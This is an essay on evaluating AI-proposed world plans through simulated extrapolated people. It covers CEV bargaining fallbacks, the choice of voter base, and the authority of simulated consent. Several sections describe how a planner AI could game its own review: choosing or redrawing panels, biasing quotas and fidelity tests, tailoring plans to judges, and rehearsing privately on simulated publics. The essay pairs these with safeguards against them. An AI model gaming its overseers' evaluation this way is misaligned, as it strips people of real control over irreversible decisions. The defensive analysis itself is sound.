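Suppose that 60 delegates favour compulsory uploading and 40 favour no uploading. Each side scores its own favourite at 10, the other side's at 0, and voluntary uploading at 8. If the talks fail, the majority expects 0.6 × 10 = 6 from the lottery and the minority expects 0.4 × 10 = 4. Voluntary uploading gives both sides 8, so all the delegates vote for it.

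The arrangement relies on the delegates not knowing that the lottery is fake. Newberry and Ord admit that real politicians would see through it, but say they can stipulate that imaginary ones don't. This is awkward for extrapolated people, who are meant to know more than living people do, because engineers would have to hide from them how their votes are counted. A real lottery would remove the deception, but could select a world that hardly anyone wants.

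Newberry and Ord also acknowledge that their parliament can produce Condorcet cycles. Deciding everything in one enormous negotiation would remove this inconsistency, but it might then be impossible in practice to work out what the delegates would agree to.

### The spoiler problem

What people will accept in a negotiation depends on the fallback, which is what they expect to happen if the talks fail. In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Thomas Cederborg describes a serious flaw he found in using a lottery as the fallback. Yudkowsky credits him in a note added to the Arbital article in 2023 and gives a simple numerical version of the problem.

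In Yudkowsky's version, 1% of people are spoilers, who sincerely want a world that would be terrible for everyone else. The fallback is a random dictator, so the lottery picks one person and that person's wishes decide everything. If it picks a spoiler, the outcome is worth −100 to each of the others. If it picks anyone else, the outcome is worth +1. Getting nothing at all is worth 0. For someone in the other 99%, the fallback is worth:

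0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01

The 99% would rather have nothing than face this lottery. The spoilers, who are the other 1%, can therefore demand almost every resource in exchange for doing no harm, and the 99% will agree.

More generally, let s be the spoilers' share of the population, g what the others gain if the lottery picks one of them, and h the harm they suffer if it picks a spoiler. The fallback is worse than nothing for the others when:

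s > g / (g + h)

With g at 1 and h at 100, the threshold is 1/101, or slightly less than 1%. If the harm were 1,000 times as large as the gain, about one person in a thousand would be enough. A reader who reviewed Cederborg's post notes that the same thing could happen among five people if one of them is a sadist. By this formula, what the sadist wants to do would have to harm the others more than four times as much as their preferred outcome would benefit them.

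Cederborg's original case is worse, because the minority wants other people to suffer. A few fanatics believe that everyone else is a heretic who deserves the greatest possible punishment, but they would accept a guaranteed lesser punishment instead of a small chance of the greatest one. Suppose the fanatics are again 1% and the greatest punishment is worth −10,000 to each heretic. The fallback is then worth 0.99 − 100 = −99.01, so the heretics' delegates would vote for a world worth −90. The worse the punishment a superintelligence can devise, the worse the bargain the delegates would accept.

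A rule against empty threats wouldn't help, because the fanatics aren't bluffing. Cederborg says that nobody noticed the flaw for over a decade, although an earlier forum post, *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, included a question about blackmail between delegates. Yudkowsky agrees that the flaw is reason enough not to use a random dictator as the fallback.

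Simply dropping the lottery brings back the original problem, since any solid majority could do whatever it liked to everyone else. Cederborg suggests ignoring a preference about a particular person unless it shows concern for her well-being or she would approve of counting it. This rule would exclude the fanatics' wish to punish heretics. Its effect in the upload case is less clear, because some supporters of compulsion sincerely believe that leaving the body would be good for those who refuse. The rule also protects only people in the base, so it would not cover digital servants that the plan had not yet created.

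A better fallback for an evaluation is to reject every proposal and let the present world continue. Spoilers then have no chance of power to give up, so they can't demand concessions in return. People content with the present would still have an advantage in any negotiation, as they do under near-unanimity.

### Separate worlds

Groups that disagree could instead divide the available resources and build different worlds. Forethought describes a society where most people want a familiar kind of good life and a smaller group wants as much total happiness as possible. The first group could have the Milky Way and the second every other reachable galaxy, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. On a smaller scale, uploads could run their computers in space and leave the Earth to people with bodies. This protects minorities well, since nobody has to live in someone else's idea of a good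 society.

It works less well when groups want the same resources for incompatible purposes. Forethought points out that two people who care about worship but worship different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. It also doesn't resolve the objections of people who care about what happens in other groups' worlds. For example, a man who believes that uploading destroys souls will still object if other people do it in orbit.

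A group could also use its share for cruelty. Yudkowsky mentions a possible rule that would let anyone with computing power create innocent minds and torture them. Others could make threats. In Forethought's example, Alice, who doesn't care about animals, threatens to mistreat them unless Bob, who does, gives her resources. If causing great suffering takes few resources, carrying out a few such threats could outweigh a lot of good elsewhere. Separate worlds would therefore need shared minimum standards and someone to enforce them, but Forethought is not sure that groups would agree on a legal system that reliably prevented threats.

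Yudkowsky rejected separate worlds as a starting point for CEV because they are "a one-way hatch". People who begin with a shared system can later vote to separate, but if they begin with separate worlds, nobody has the authority to correct mistakes in the terms of the division.

### The selfish majority

Most of these rules offer little protection if the majority's considered wishes are cruel. In 2004, Yudkowsky worried that perhaps only 20% of people were nice or cared about being nice. The Arbital article supposes that 90% of extrapolated people would vote for a world where they had rights but could enslave and hurt artificial people. The artificial people would not be in the base because they would not exist yet. Counting strength of preference would not protect them either, because in this scenario the 90% enjoy their power enough to outweigh even strong objections from the rest.

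Contributors who expected this would have little reason to give up control of the AI. Being fair to the 90% would mean being unfair to the slaves. Keeping control would not betray the project's supporters, since the 90% would not be among them. The contributors also could not tell themselves that giving up control was deferring to wiser people, because they would still reject the result after extrapolation. Yudkowsky proposes a three-stage procedure.

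1. The AI extrapolates everyone alive. It removes any worry they have about a later check, so that the prospect of a veto doesn't affect the result.
2. It extrapolates the contributors, giving more weight to those who contributed more. They vote on whether everyone's result is too horrible to allow. If they let it through, the AI acts on it.
3. If they block it, the AI extrapolates everyone again, but leaves out the parts of people's decision-making that would ignore others' wishes and welfare if they had unchecked power. The contributors vote on this fallback too, and if they block it, the AI shuts down.

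There is a reply to anyone who objects to the filter in the third stage. If Alice complains that the AI has left out the part of her that would act without regard for others, she is demanding consideration from the contributors that this part of her would never have shown them.

The check gives the contributors some of the decision back, but much less than full control. They can choose only between three outcomes (everyone's result, the filtered result or a shutdown) and can't write their own. A choice among three options carries log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of information, whereas picking freely from a million worlds would carry about 20. Yudkowsky used the 1.6-bit figure in 2004, when he suggested that programmers who disliked a result should have at least three attempts at choosing a method, though he thought they should be extremely reluctant to go through sixteen. He would let them shut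 the process down but not steer it.

People who can veto worlds repeatedly can use the veto to choose the outcome, as well as to stop a bad one. Suppose the planner offers 1,000 worlds and everyone's extrapolated judgment approves 50 of them. Contributors with an unlimited veto could block 49 and keep their favourite. Giving them a small fixed number of vetoes, and publishing a reason for each, would make it harder to select a world this way.

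The check also depends on the contributors being kinder than everyone else, and the weighting could let one large funder decide the vote. Someone has to program the filter and decide which wishes ignore other people's welfare. The filter might not remove the wish to upload people by force for their own good. In an evaluation, a published minimum standard that forbids slavery would block the slave-owning world without giving contributors a special vote, but it would not block horrors that nobody had thought to list.

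### When the choice of base changes the verdict

Even if the organisers settle on a simple majority, the choice of base can decide whether the upload plan passes. In this invented example, people fall into three groups according to their views before extrapolation. The second column shows how many in each group approve of the plan afterwards.

| Group | Approve | Share of the living | Share of contributors |
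|---|---|---|---|
| At ease with life in software | 90% | 30% | 70% |
| Mixed feelings | 40% | 50% | 25% |
| Believe a person needs a body | 10% | 20% | 5% |

Approval in each base is the sum of each group's share multiplied by its approval rate:

living people: 0.30 × 90 + 0.50 × 40 + 0.20 × 10 = 49%

contributors: 0.70 × 90 + 0.25 × 40 + 0.05 × 10 = 73.5%

The plan narrowly fails if everyone alive counts and passes easily if only contributors count. Each group has the same opinions in both calculations, and only its share of the base changes.

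The base matters this much because the groups still disagree after extrapolation. If their approval rates had converged to 55%, 50% and 45%, the two totals would have been 50.5% and about 53.3%, and the plan would have passed either way. The result also depends on the approval threshold. The plan fails in both bases at 95%, but at 60% the result still depends on the base.

The 49% figure is also very close to half. The simulated panels in the Korean reactor test were off by 10 to 29 percentage points, and a simulation with errors that large could not show whether the true figure for living people was above or below half. The organisers would need to estimate the error for each base before they could tell a real difference between bases from a simulation error.

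### Testing several bases

Organisers can measure how much the verdict depends on the base instead of arguing about which base is correct. Before they see any results, they should write down several bases that reasonable people could defend, along with the weights, the question and the combination rule. They then run the evaluation with each base and publish all the verdicts. The table adds two bases and two other versions of the plan to the invented example, with a simple majority as the rule.

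| Base | Compulsory uploading | Voluntary uploading | Uploading with one company in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone alive | 49.0% | 74.0% | 24.5% |
| Contributors | 73.5% | 87.3% | 36.8% |
| People likely to be alive in thirty years | 55.5% | 77.8% | 27.8% |
| The three groups with equal weight | 46.7% | 70.0% | 23.3% |

The three groups make up 40%, 45% and 15% of the third base. Their approval rates are 95%, 75% and 40% for voluntary uploading, and 45%, 20% and 5% for the version that one company controls.

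Voluntary uploading passes in every base and company control fails in every base, so the organisers don't have to settle whose judgment should count for these two plans. Compulsory uploading passes in two bases and fails in two. The organisers should report this split and not treat the bases as votes, because anyone could win such a vote by adding bases that favour their side.

The test's reliability depends on the list of bases. If the list is too narrow, the test will miss disagreements, and if it includes a base of five enthusiasts, the verdict on almost any plan will flip. Yudkowsky's treatment of Dennis, who thinks he should own the world, suggests one way to screen the list. Yudkowsky would delete people's own names from any advice they gave him about whom an AI should serve. Similarly, the organisers could require a general reason for each base that doesn't depend on who proposed it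 or on its likely verdict. "People likely to be alive in thirty years" meets this requirement because they would live with the finished plan. Known opponents of the plan could also nominate a base before the evaluation begins.

A break-even figure shows how fragile the verdict is. Suppose the share of people at ease with life in software changes, while the other two groups stay in the same proportion to each other (five to two). Together, those two groups approve of compulsory uploading at a rate of (20 + 2) / 70, or about 31.4%. If x is the first group's share, the plan reaches half when:

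90x + 31.4(1 − x) = 50

This gives an x of about 32%. The first group makes up 30% of living people, so raising its share of the base by about two percentage points would reverse the result. For voluntary uploading, 65% of the other two groups combined approve, so the plan passes whatever the first group's share. The organisers could test combination rules the same way by choosing a few in advance and reporting the result for every pairing of rule and base.

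### What to do about a flip

Rejecting a plan whose verdict depends on the base is the safest choice if the present is tolerable. This rule gives every base a veto. That may be right for a plan to remove everyone's body, but it would be harsh on hungry people if one base rejected a new way of distributing food by a single point.

Postponing makes sense if the organisers expect to learn something. Research might settle a dispute about whether uploads are conscious, but waiting probably won't settle a dispute about the value of having a body. While the organisers wait, people will die of diseases that the plan would have ended. Yudkowsky wanted a young CEV system to postpone rather than guess when people's wishes were too chaotic to predict. It would leave the question pending and call a programmer, or else suspend itself or shut down.

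The organisers could also look for a version that leaves more options open. Voluntary uploading is the obvious candidate, since all four bases approve of it and people who stay behind could join later. A first stage might upload a few thousand volunteers and then stop for ten years. Even this would be irreversible for the volunteers if nobody could return them to their bodies. The volunteers would also have been enthusiastic from the beginning, so their reports would be weak evidence of how reluctant people would fare.

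Another response is to put the question to real people, for example in a deliberative poll. They could give their opinion of the plan and say which of the conflicting bases should decide it. But a poll still requires choosing a base, because somebody has to decide who is eligible to take part. Participants also can't reflect for as long as their simulations could. If they reject the plan by 52 to 48, their answer may differ from that of the simulated living people only because of sampling error.

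In the invented example, the best response is to ask the planner to develop the voluntary version, because it keeps most of the benefits and removes the part that the bases disagree about. Plans that can't be divided this way are harder. Altering the climate of the whole planet, for instance, has no voluntary version. If such a plan is irreversible, a flip is a good reason to reject or postpone it unless delay would also cause irreversible harm.

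### Inspecting a result without overriding it

Organisers who dislike one of the verdicts may look for a mistake in the simulation that produced it. They may find a real one, but they may also be looking for an excuse to reject the verdict. Arbital considers what the ancient Greeks should have done if they had invented superintelligence. If they had programmed in their own values, they would have asked for glorious deaths in battle. Extrapolating their judgment might have corrected this, but if they had looked at the result before acting on it, the lack of glorious deaths would have horrified them. They might then have overridden it and lost the benefit of extrapolation.

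Inspecting a system's conclusions helps people find faults, but it also lets them reject conclusions that are merely unwelcome. The Greeks could have avoided this temptation by refusing to look at what their system concluded, but then a hidden fault might have led it to turn the world into paperclips, and nobody would have stopped it.

Yudkowsky's Last Judge is meant to keep some of the benefit of inspection while limiting the temptation. Arbital suggests shutting the judge in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is 0, so that the programmers learn only that the result failed. This prevents them from adjusting the system towards a future they prefer, but also from finding out what went wrong. Looking at the result may also be dangerous, because a simulated future could contain material that manipulates anyone who sees it.

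Organisers of an evaluation could separate the two tasks by having auditors examine how the simulation worked before they learn its verdict. The auditors would check whether the simulated people had accurate information and heard both sides, and whether irrelevant changes to the wording altered their answers. If a simulated Greek stopped wanting a glorious death because the system had falsely told him that the gods had abolished war, the auditors should report an error. If he changed his mind after long conversations with soldiers' widows, they have found no error, even if they would hate the result.

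Some faults will show up only in the verdict. If an evaluation approves a world of paperclips, the organisers should investigate even if the audit found nothing. But somebody has to read the result for the evaluation to inform people, and they will always be tempted to run it again. Arbital warns against making a dozen attempts at defining CEV, because the one that finally passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden.

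Even honest reruns can mislead, because each one adds another chance of approval. Suppose that a flawed simulation has a 10% chance of approving the upload plan each time the engineers run it, independently of the earlier runs. The chance of at least one approval in three runs is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, and in twelve runs it is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%. Organisers who stopped at the first approval could present it as the corrected result. Before each rerun, they should therefore have to name the error they have found, and they should have to publish every earlier verdict alongside the last one.

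## Keeping the planner from choosing its own judges

Publishing every verdict makes it harder to hide reruns, but a planner can also influence an evaluation before any verdict exists by changing who answers, while leaving everyone's judgment the same. If 49% of living people would approve of compulsory uploading after extrapolation, a small change in who answers is enough to produce a majority.

### How a planner can influence who judges

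The simplest way for a planner to get its plan approved is to pick the reviewers. About four billion people would approve of the plan, so a planner that chose 500 of them could get a unanimous verdict even if every simulation were accurate.

Defining the strata, the groups that a sample must contain in set proportions, has a smaller effect that is harder to notice. In the earlier example, people at ease with life in software, who mostly approved, made up 30% of the living. If the planner estimated this share from internet users and got 35%, expected approval would rise from 49% to about 52%.

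The planner could also influence which simulations count as faithful. Suppose engineers simulate 1,000 people, of whom 490 approve and 510 reject, and then discard simulations that match their originals too poorly. People with unusual opinions are harder to simulate, so the test might remove 10% of those who approve and 20% of those who reject. That leaves 441 who approve and 408 who reject, so 52% now approve, although nobody has altered any of the remaining simulations.

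A planner that can't influence the selection rules could still ask for new panels until one approves, or keep the panel and change the proposal to suit its members. A random panel of 500 would contain 245 supporters on average and needs 251 for a majority, so the planner has to win over about six people. If ten members come from one valley, a promise to reproduce that valley in software might be enough, though it would mean nothing to almost everyone else. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) gives some evidence that language models adjust to a known judge in this way. In one experiment, models chose which side of a question to defend, and switched sides much more often when they learned that the judge held the opposite view.

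This can happen without the planner intending it, as with worlds selected for their inhabitants' approval. AI systems trained on people's ratings can learn to get better ratings without doing better work. If a planner can propose quotas or fidelity tests along with its plans, and engineers keep whatever has led to approval before, they will tend to end up with settings that favour approval. Each setting may have a respectable reason, and one of them may remove religious objectors without anyone having noticed.

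### Redrawing the panel

If p is the chance that one panel shows a majority, and each new panel is an independent draw, then:

chance that at least one of k panels approves = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

When 49% of the population would approve, a random panel of 500 has a majority in favor about 31% of the time. The chance of at least one such majority is 67% with three panels and about 98% with ten (1 − 0.69¹⁰). A planner that may draw ten panels will therefore almost certainly get its approval.

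The table shows what happens with larger panels. The last column assumes that a biased quota or simulation has raised expected approval to 52%.

| Panel size | One fair panel approves | At least one of ten fair panels approves | One biased panel approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 31% | 98% | 80% |
| 5,000 | 8% | 55% | 99.8% |
| 50,000 | Less than 0.001% | Less than 0.01% | Nearly 100% |

Redrawing works because small panels often differ from the population by chance. Larger panels tend to differ less, which leaves the planner less to exploit. But a larger sample doesn't reduce bias, and in the last column it only makes the wrong verdict more certain. Using more simulated people therefore helps against redrawing, but an organiser who worries about bias has to examine how engineers chose and built them.

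### When the planner and the reviewers share a model

A single language model might both write the plan and simulate all the people who judge it. Each simulated reviewer would then be based on a different person's records, but the same model would fill in everything the records leave out.

Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, first reported how this affects simulated political debates. They had Republican and Democratic agents debate gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration with a third agent, which was told only that it was an American. After each round, the agents rated how serious the problem was from 0 to 10. The third agent kept roughly the same opinion throughout, and the partisans moved towards that opinion. They still did so when the researchers left the third agent out. Pairs of Republican agents became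 more moderate when they talked to each other, whereas real groups of like-minded people often become more extreme.

The researchers then trained the model on 2,000 answers it had given while playing a partisan, which took less than ten minutes on one graphics card. The debating agents kept the same personas but drifted towards the partisan's political position. Anyone able to retrain the model could therefore shift a whole panel without changing any reviewer's record, and an auditor who checked only the records would not detect the change.

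Later work confirms part of this. Jang and colleagues used the same debate format for their simulated Koreans, who also tended to end up in the same place whatever their starting opinions. The pull is not equally visible in every model, though. Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, had groups of three agents diagnose diseases from symptoms over several rounds. They described each agent's change of opinion as the sum of two pulls:

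change = α × (neighbour's opinion − own opinion) + β × (anchor − own opinion)

The anchor is the model's hidden opinion, and α and β measure the strength of each pull. If agents only averaged their opinions, none could become more confident in a diagnosis than the most confident agent was at the start. Agents running on Llama-3.1-70B often exceeded that limit, and the anchor helped predict runs that the researchers had not used to estimate it. The anchor made almost no difference to predictions for Qwen3-32B and made them worse for gpt-oss-20b. The estimated anchors for these two models were also closer to the agents' first answers than for Llama. A panel whose opinions hardly change may therefore still reflect the model's opinion, because its members may have started near it.

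A slight shared leaning can also grow when agents conform. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, adapts a formula from physics. Let m be a group's average opinion, from −1 if everyone rejects a plan to 1 if everyone approves. In the simplest version:

next m = tanh(c × m + b)

Here c is how strongly agents conform, b is the leaning they share, and tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. A leaning of 0.05 would give 52.5% approval in a group with no other influence. With that leaning, the group settles at about 55% if c is 0.5 and about 94% if c is 1.5. In Okawa's experiments, six identical agents compared answers written by two models, one of which was the model the agents ran on. When Okawa set the agents to respond with little randomness, a preference for their own model's answers became the consensus within a round or two. Mixing different kinds of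 agents weakened the effect.

Using several models doesn't remove shared errors, as studies of AI judges show. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one statement followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, where 0 would mean independent errors and 1 would mean identical ones. The number of independent judges that would provide as much information is:

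effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of φ, the panel is equivalent to k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent judges. Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that number above 2.6. Human annotators' errors were less correlated. More elaborate ways of weighting the votes barely helped.

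Better models don't solve the problem either. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models and found that more accurate ones made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (September 2026), Hossain, Yousefi and Lim tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. Each was right 91 to 93% of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Copies of one model are worse still, and *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 in juries made up of copies of a Qwen3 model. With the smallest version, going from one juror to five raised accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

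These tasks had agreed answers, so researchers could count the errors. Nobody can yet do that for extrapolated judgments, but even a weak correlation between errors would matter on a large panel. If the errors of 500 simulated reviewers had a correlation of 0.05, they would average out only as well as the errors of 19 independent reviewers. Correlated errors also mean that organisers can't apply the formula for repeated panels to panels that share a model, because ten such panels that all approve may be repeating one mistake.

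Correlation between the planner's oversights and the reviewers' is a separate problem. Suppose the planner overlooks a disastrous flaw in 10% of its plans, and the model simulating the reviewers would also miss 10% of such flaws. If the oversights are independent, a flaw gets past both in 1% of plans. If their correlation is 0.56, the average Hossain and colleagues found among the three leading models, a flaw gets past both in about 6% of plans (0.01 + 0.56 × 0.09). Simulating the reviewers with another company's model is still worthwhile, but organisers shouldn't treat it as an independent check.

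### Fixing the rules before the proposal

The first safeguard is to fix the rules before anyone involved has seen the proposal. These rules include the base, the question, the combination rule, the sample size, the strata and the fidelity test. The organisers should then draw the panel only after the planner has submitted its final plan. This order prevents people from choosing rules to suit the plan and the planner from fitting the plan to particular reviewers.

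A rule chosen early can still be bad. A base of internet users would favour uploading even if the organisers had chosen that base years before. If the organisers use one panel for several plans, the planner can learn from earlier verdicts which concessions the members like, so each new plan needs a new panel. Whoever sets the rules may also guess what sort of plan is coming, particularly if the planner's developers take part.

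### Drawing the panel by lottery

A public lottery keeps the planner from picking individuals. Citizens' assemblies, in which residents discuss policy, have chosen their members by lottery for years, and their organisers have found that a fair draw is harder to arrange than it sounds.

*Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) describes how members of these assemblies are usually chosen. Organisers invite thousands of randomly chosen people, and typically 2 to 5% respond. The volunteers are not representative (graduates, for example, are more likely to accept), so the organisers set quotas for characteristics such as age, sex and education. An algorithm then picks a panel that meets all the quotas.

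Quotas conflict with giving everyone the same chance. Suppose 300 people volunteer for 30 places, 200 of them are graduates, and the quotas reserve 20 places for non-graduates. Each non-graduate then has a 20% chance of selection and each graduate has a 5% chance. A draw without quotas would give everyone a 10% chance, but on average about two-thirds of the panel would be graduates.

There are usually many ways to satisfy six or seven overlapping quotas, and some are much fairer to individuals than others. The older algorithm that Flanigan and colleagues examined added people one at a time and was designed only to avoid breaking a quota. In nine of ten real assemblies, it gave at least one volunteer almost no chance of selection. People with several overrepresented characteristics were the least likely to be selected.

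Flanigan and colleagues' algorithm, LEXIMIN, raises the lowest selection chance of any volunteer as high as the quotas allow, then does the same for the second lowest, and so on. It starts with a few valid panels and calculates the fairest probabilities for choosing among them. It then adds the panel that would most improve fairness, recalculates the probabilities, and repeats this until no further panel would help. In the same ten assemblies, it gave the least likely volunteer between 26% and 65% of the chance an equal draw would have given.

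The final draw can be public. For an assembly in Michigan, the researchers converted the result into 1,000 numbered panels, and lottery machines drew the three digits that selected one. Volunteers could see beforehand how many of the panels included them.

De Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, point out that LEXIMIN spreads its probability over only a few of the possible panels. As a result, some groups without a quota may have no chance of fair representation. In a large pool, volunteers can also greatly raise their chances by lying about their characteristics. De Azevedo and Gölz instead make every panel that meets the quotas equally likely. Their program gives the same result as drawing names at random, checking the quotas and starting again until a draw meets them. Redrawing is harmless here because the check covers only the quotas, and nobody yet knows how the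 panel will judge the plan. However, this method treats individuals less equally than LEXIMIN does. Across 47 assemblies, the volunteer least likely to be chosen had an average chance of 3.4%, compared with 8.0% under LEXIMIN.

No algorithm can determine which quotas organisers should use. Climate Assembly UK set quotas for attitudes to climate change as well as for age, sex, education and similar characteristics, according to *Creating pathways to just and sustainable food systems with citizen assemblies*. A quota for attitudes to uploading could likewise stop enthusiasts from filling the panel. But someone would have to write the survey question that sorts people into supporters and opponents, and in the upload example, an error of five percentage points in one quota can reverse the verdict.

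A lottery also can't correct for gaps in the list of people it draws from. Simulation spares people from giving up a weekend, but they still have to agree to long interviews, so the volunteers will again differ from everyone else. Earlier choices, such as which towns receive invitations, also affect who can be drawn. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) addresses the choice of towns.

### A separate body for the simulations

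The planner should not build the simulations that judge its plans. A separate body could interview the people, choose the model, build the simulations and run the fidelity test. A second team should audit them, because builders may overlook their own mistakes. The auditors should test the model as well as the reviewers' records. For example, they could prompt it to evaluate the plan without a persona, then check whether the simulated reviewers' opinions drift towards that evaluation.

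*Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes to remedy drift more directly by explicitly setting how each agent changes its beliefs, instead of leaving this to the model. That would make the process easier to inspect. But the builders would have to decide how stubborn each reviewer is, and a planner with access to those settings would have another way to influence the result.

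Independence also depends on who appoints the body. The French Citizens' Convention for Climate had three guarantors, who oversaw the impartiality of the process and reported after every session, and a separate governing committee. *"Co-construction" in deliberative democracy* describes how the prime minister asked for both and nominated the committee's two chairs, who then chose 13 more members. An AI company that appointed the builders and auditors of its planner's reviewers would have similar influence. Even a fully independent body might have to rent its model from the company that made the planner, or from a competitor whose model makes many of the same mistakes.

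### Logging every run

The published log should include tests and crashes as well as earlier verdicts, because engineers could otherwise leave out an unwelcome result by calling it a test. Someone outside the project should keep the log, and the program should write each entry before it reveals the verdict.

The organisers can also use the log to get a better answer than the most favourable panel gives. If they have run ten independent panels of 500, they can combine them into one panel of 5,000, which reduces the chance of a misleading majority from 98% to about 8%. Combining the panels does not correct errors they share.

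A planner that runs on the same model as the reviewers can simulate its own public, try thousands of versions of a plan on it, and submit the one that did best. The official log won't include these private rehearsals, only one plan, one panel and one approval. Drawing the panel late doesn't prevent this, since the planner can rehearse on simulated people similar to those the lottery is likely to select. Organisers could require the planner's developers to log its internal work too, but they would have to trust the developers to do so.

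### Comparing simulations with living people

The last safeguard is to check the simulations against some of the real people. After the simulations have finished, the organisers pick some of the reviewers at random, give them the same materials, and compare their answers with the simulated ones. The builders must not know in advance who will be picked, or they could simulate those people more carefully.

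The size of the subset determines which errors it can find. Suppose simulated and real answers differ for 30% of people, mostly in ways that cancel out. The margin of error for the simulation's average bias is then roughly:

margin = 1.96 × √(0.30 / n)

With 100 living people, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points. That would probably reveal the largest errors in the Korean reactor test, but not the three-point bias that turns 49% into 52%. Reducing the margin to three points would take about 1,300 people, more than twice the size of the simulated panel of 500. For a close vote, this comparison therefore costs more than convening a real panel of 500.

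The subset also has to be random. On HABERMOLT, a public website where AI agents deliberate on behalf of their users, people can edit or withdraw what their agents have said. Each week, a language model picks the agent's action most likely to misrepresent the user and emails it to them for review (Low, Duys and colleagues, *HABERMOLT*, 2026). This makes good use of people's limited attention, but a model may miss misrepresentations that match its own assumptions. There is some reason to expect this, since opinions that agents wrote from stored profiles were more alike than those written after an interview on the topic, and agents hosted elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, did no better.

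This comparison has the same limit as the test of a single reviewer's twin, because no living person can check a simulated century of reflection. A planner could choose as judges the simulations that change in a convenient direction over that century, and still pass every comparison with the people they represent.

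## What authority simulated judgments have

Suppose that every safeguard works. The organisers fixed the rules in advance, drew the panel by a fair lottery and built accurate simulations, and 70% of the simulated people approve compulsory uploading after a century of reflection. The organisers might treat this result as evidence that the plan is probably good, since people who know more and have thought longer tend to judge better. They might also treat it as authorisation to carry out the plan, even on people who object.

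Evidence doesn't automatically give anyone authority. A patient who believes her surgeon that she needs an operation still has the right to refuse it. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund calls it the "expert/boss fallacy" to assume that someone who knows better is therefore entitled to rule.

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz argues that an authority is legitimate over a person if she would more reliably do what she has good reason to do by following its directions than by relying on her own judgment. An accurate simulation of her better-informed self might pass this test more easily than any government. But Raz also holds that on some matters, deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. Choosing a spouse is an obvious example, and giving up one's body is probably another. His account therefore gives people a reason to defer to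 simulations about whether uploads are conscious, but a much weaker reason to let simulations decide who must be uploaded.

### Hypothetical consent

Ronald Dworkin argued in *The Original Position* (1973), an essay on John Rawls's theory of justice, that a hypothetical contract is not a contract at all. Rawls asks what principles people would agree to if they didn't know their own place in society. In Dworkin's example, the owner of a painting doesn't know its value on Monday and would have sold it for $100 that day. On Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. Nobody can make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday because he would have agreed on Monday. Dworkin's objection also applies if a defender of extrapolation replies that the plan doesn't impose anything on people whose extrapolated selves agreed to it.

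An extrapolated version of a person knows more than the real one, so its agreement is better evidence about what the real person has reason to do. But the real person still hasn't agreed. A dealer may know that an owner would gladly sell her painting if she knew it was a forgery, but that doesn't entitle the dealer to take the painting and leave the money on her table.

Dworkin's essay also suggests a use for hypothetical consent. Two people playing poker discover that a card is missing from the deck. One suggests abandoning the hand, but the other refuses because he is about to win. He would certainly have agreed to abandon it if someone had raised the possibility of a missing card before the game. That doesn't bind him now, but it shows that abandoning the hand is so plainly fair that only someone with a stake in it would object.

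Hypothetical consent can therefore help show that a plan is justifiable to the people it affects. Tomas, the farmer from the earlier example, has not yet been uploaded and doesn't want to be. If his simulated self approves because of new evidence that uploads are conscious, the organisers can show Tomas that evidence, but if it approves for reasons he could never follow, they can tell him little more than that it approved.

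David Enoch's *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (2017) distinguishes two things that people may want consent to protect, sovereignty and non-alienation. Sovereignty is having the final say over one's own life, and it requires actual consent. Non-alienation is having a life that fits one's deepest commitments. Hypothetical consent, meaning what someone would agree to if asked, can matter for non-alienation. Doctors treating an unconscious patient may have to rely on what she would probably want, but once she wakes up, they have to ask her. Hypothetical consent is therefore more useful for the man with severe dementia than for Tomas, who can answer for himself.

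### The boundary problem

The organisers could seek authorisation from a real public by holding a vote on the plan, or on whether the simulated verdict should be binding. But they would first have to decide who can vote. In *Democratic Theory and the Boundary Problem* (1983), Frederick Whelan argues that democratic procedures can't settle this. A vote on who belongs to the people needs voters, and choosing those voters by another vote raises the same question again.

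Existing democracies mostly inherit their boundaries from wars, treaties and earlier laws, and their voters can then admit others. A plan for all of humanity has no electorate to inherit. Suppose the world consists of three countries. The largest has 60% of the population, and 70% of its people approve of the plan. The other two have 20% of the population each, and 40% of their people approve. The plan wins 58% of all votes but loses in two of the three countries. People can't vote on whether to count by person or by country unless they have already chosen how to count that vote.

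Whelan's argument allows that some boundaries are better than others, but someone has to defend the choice with reasons other than a vote. The best-known basis for such a defense is the principle of all affected interests, which gives a say to everyone whose interests a decision affects. Robert Goodin argues in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that this principle explains much of the appeal of ordinary boundaries, because people who live in the same territory usually affect one another's interests.

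Goodin then points out that the principle can be circular, because who is affected depends on what the voters decide, which depends on who the voters are. This is especially serious when the plan determines who will exist. In this invented example, the organisers count future inhabitants only if the plan will bring them into existence, and give them half the total weight.

| | Living people who approve | Inhabitants who approve | Result if inhabitants count | Result if they don't |
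|---|---|---|---|---|
| First plan | 49% | 99% | 74% | 49% |
| Second plan | 60% | 10% | 35% | 60% |

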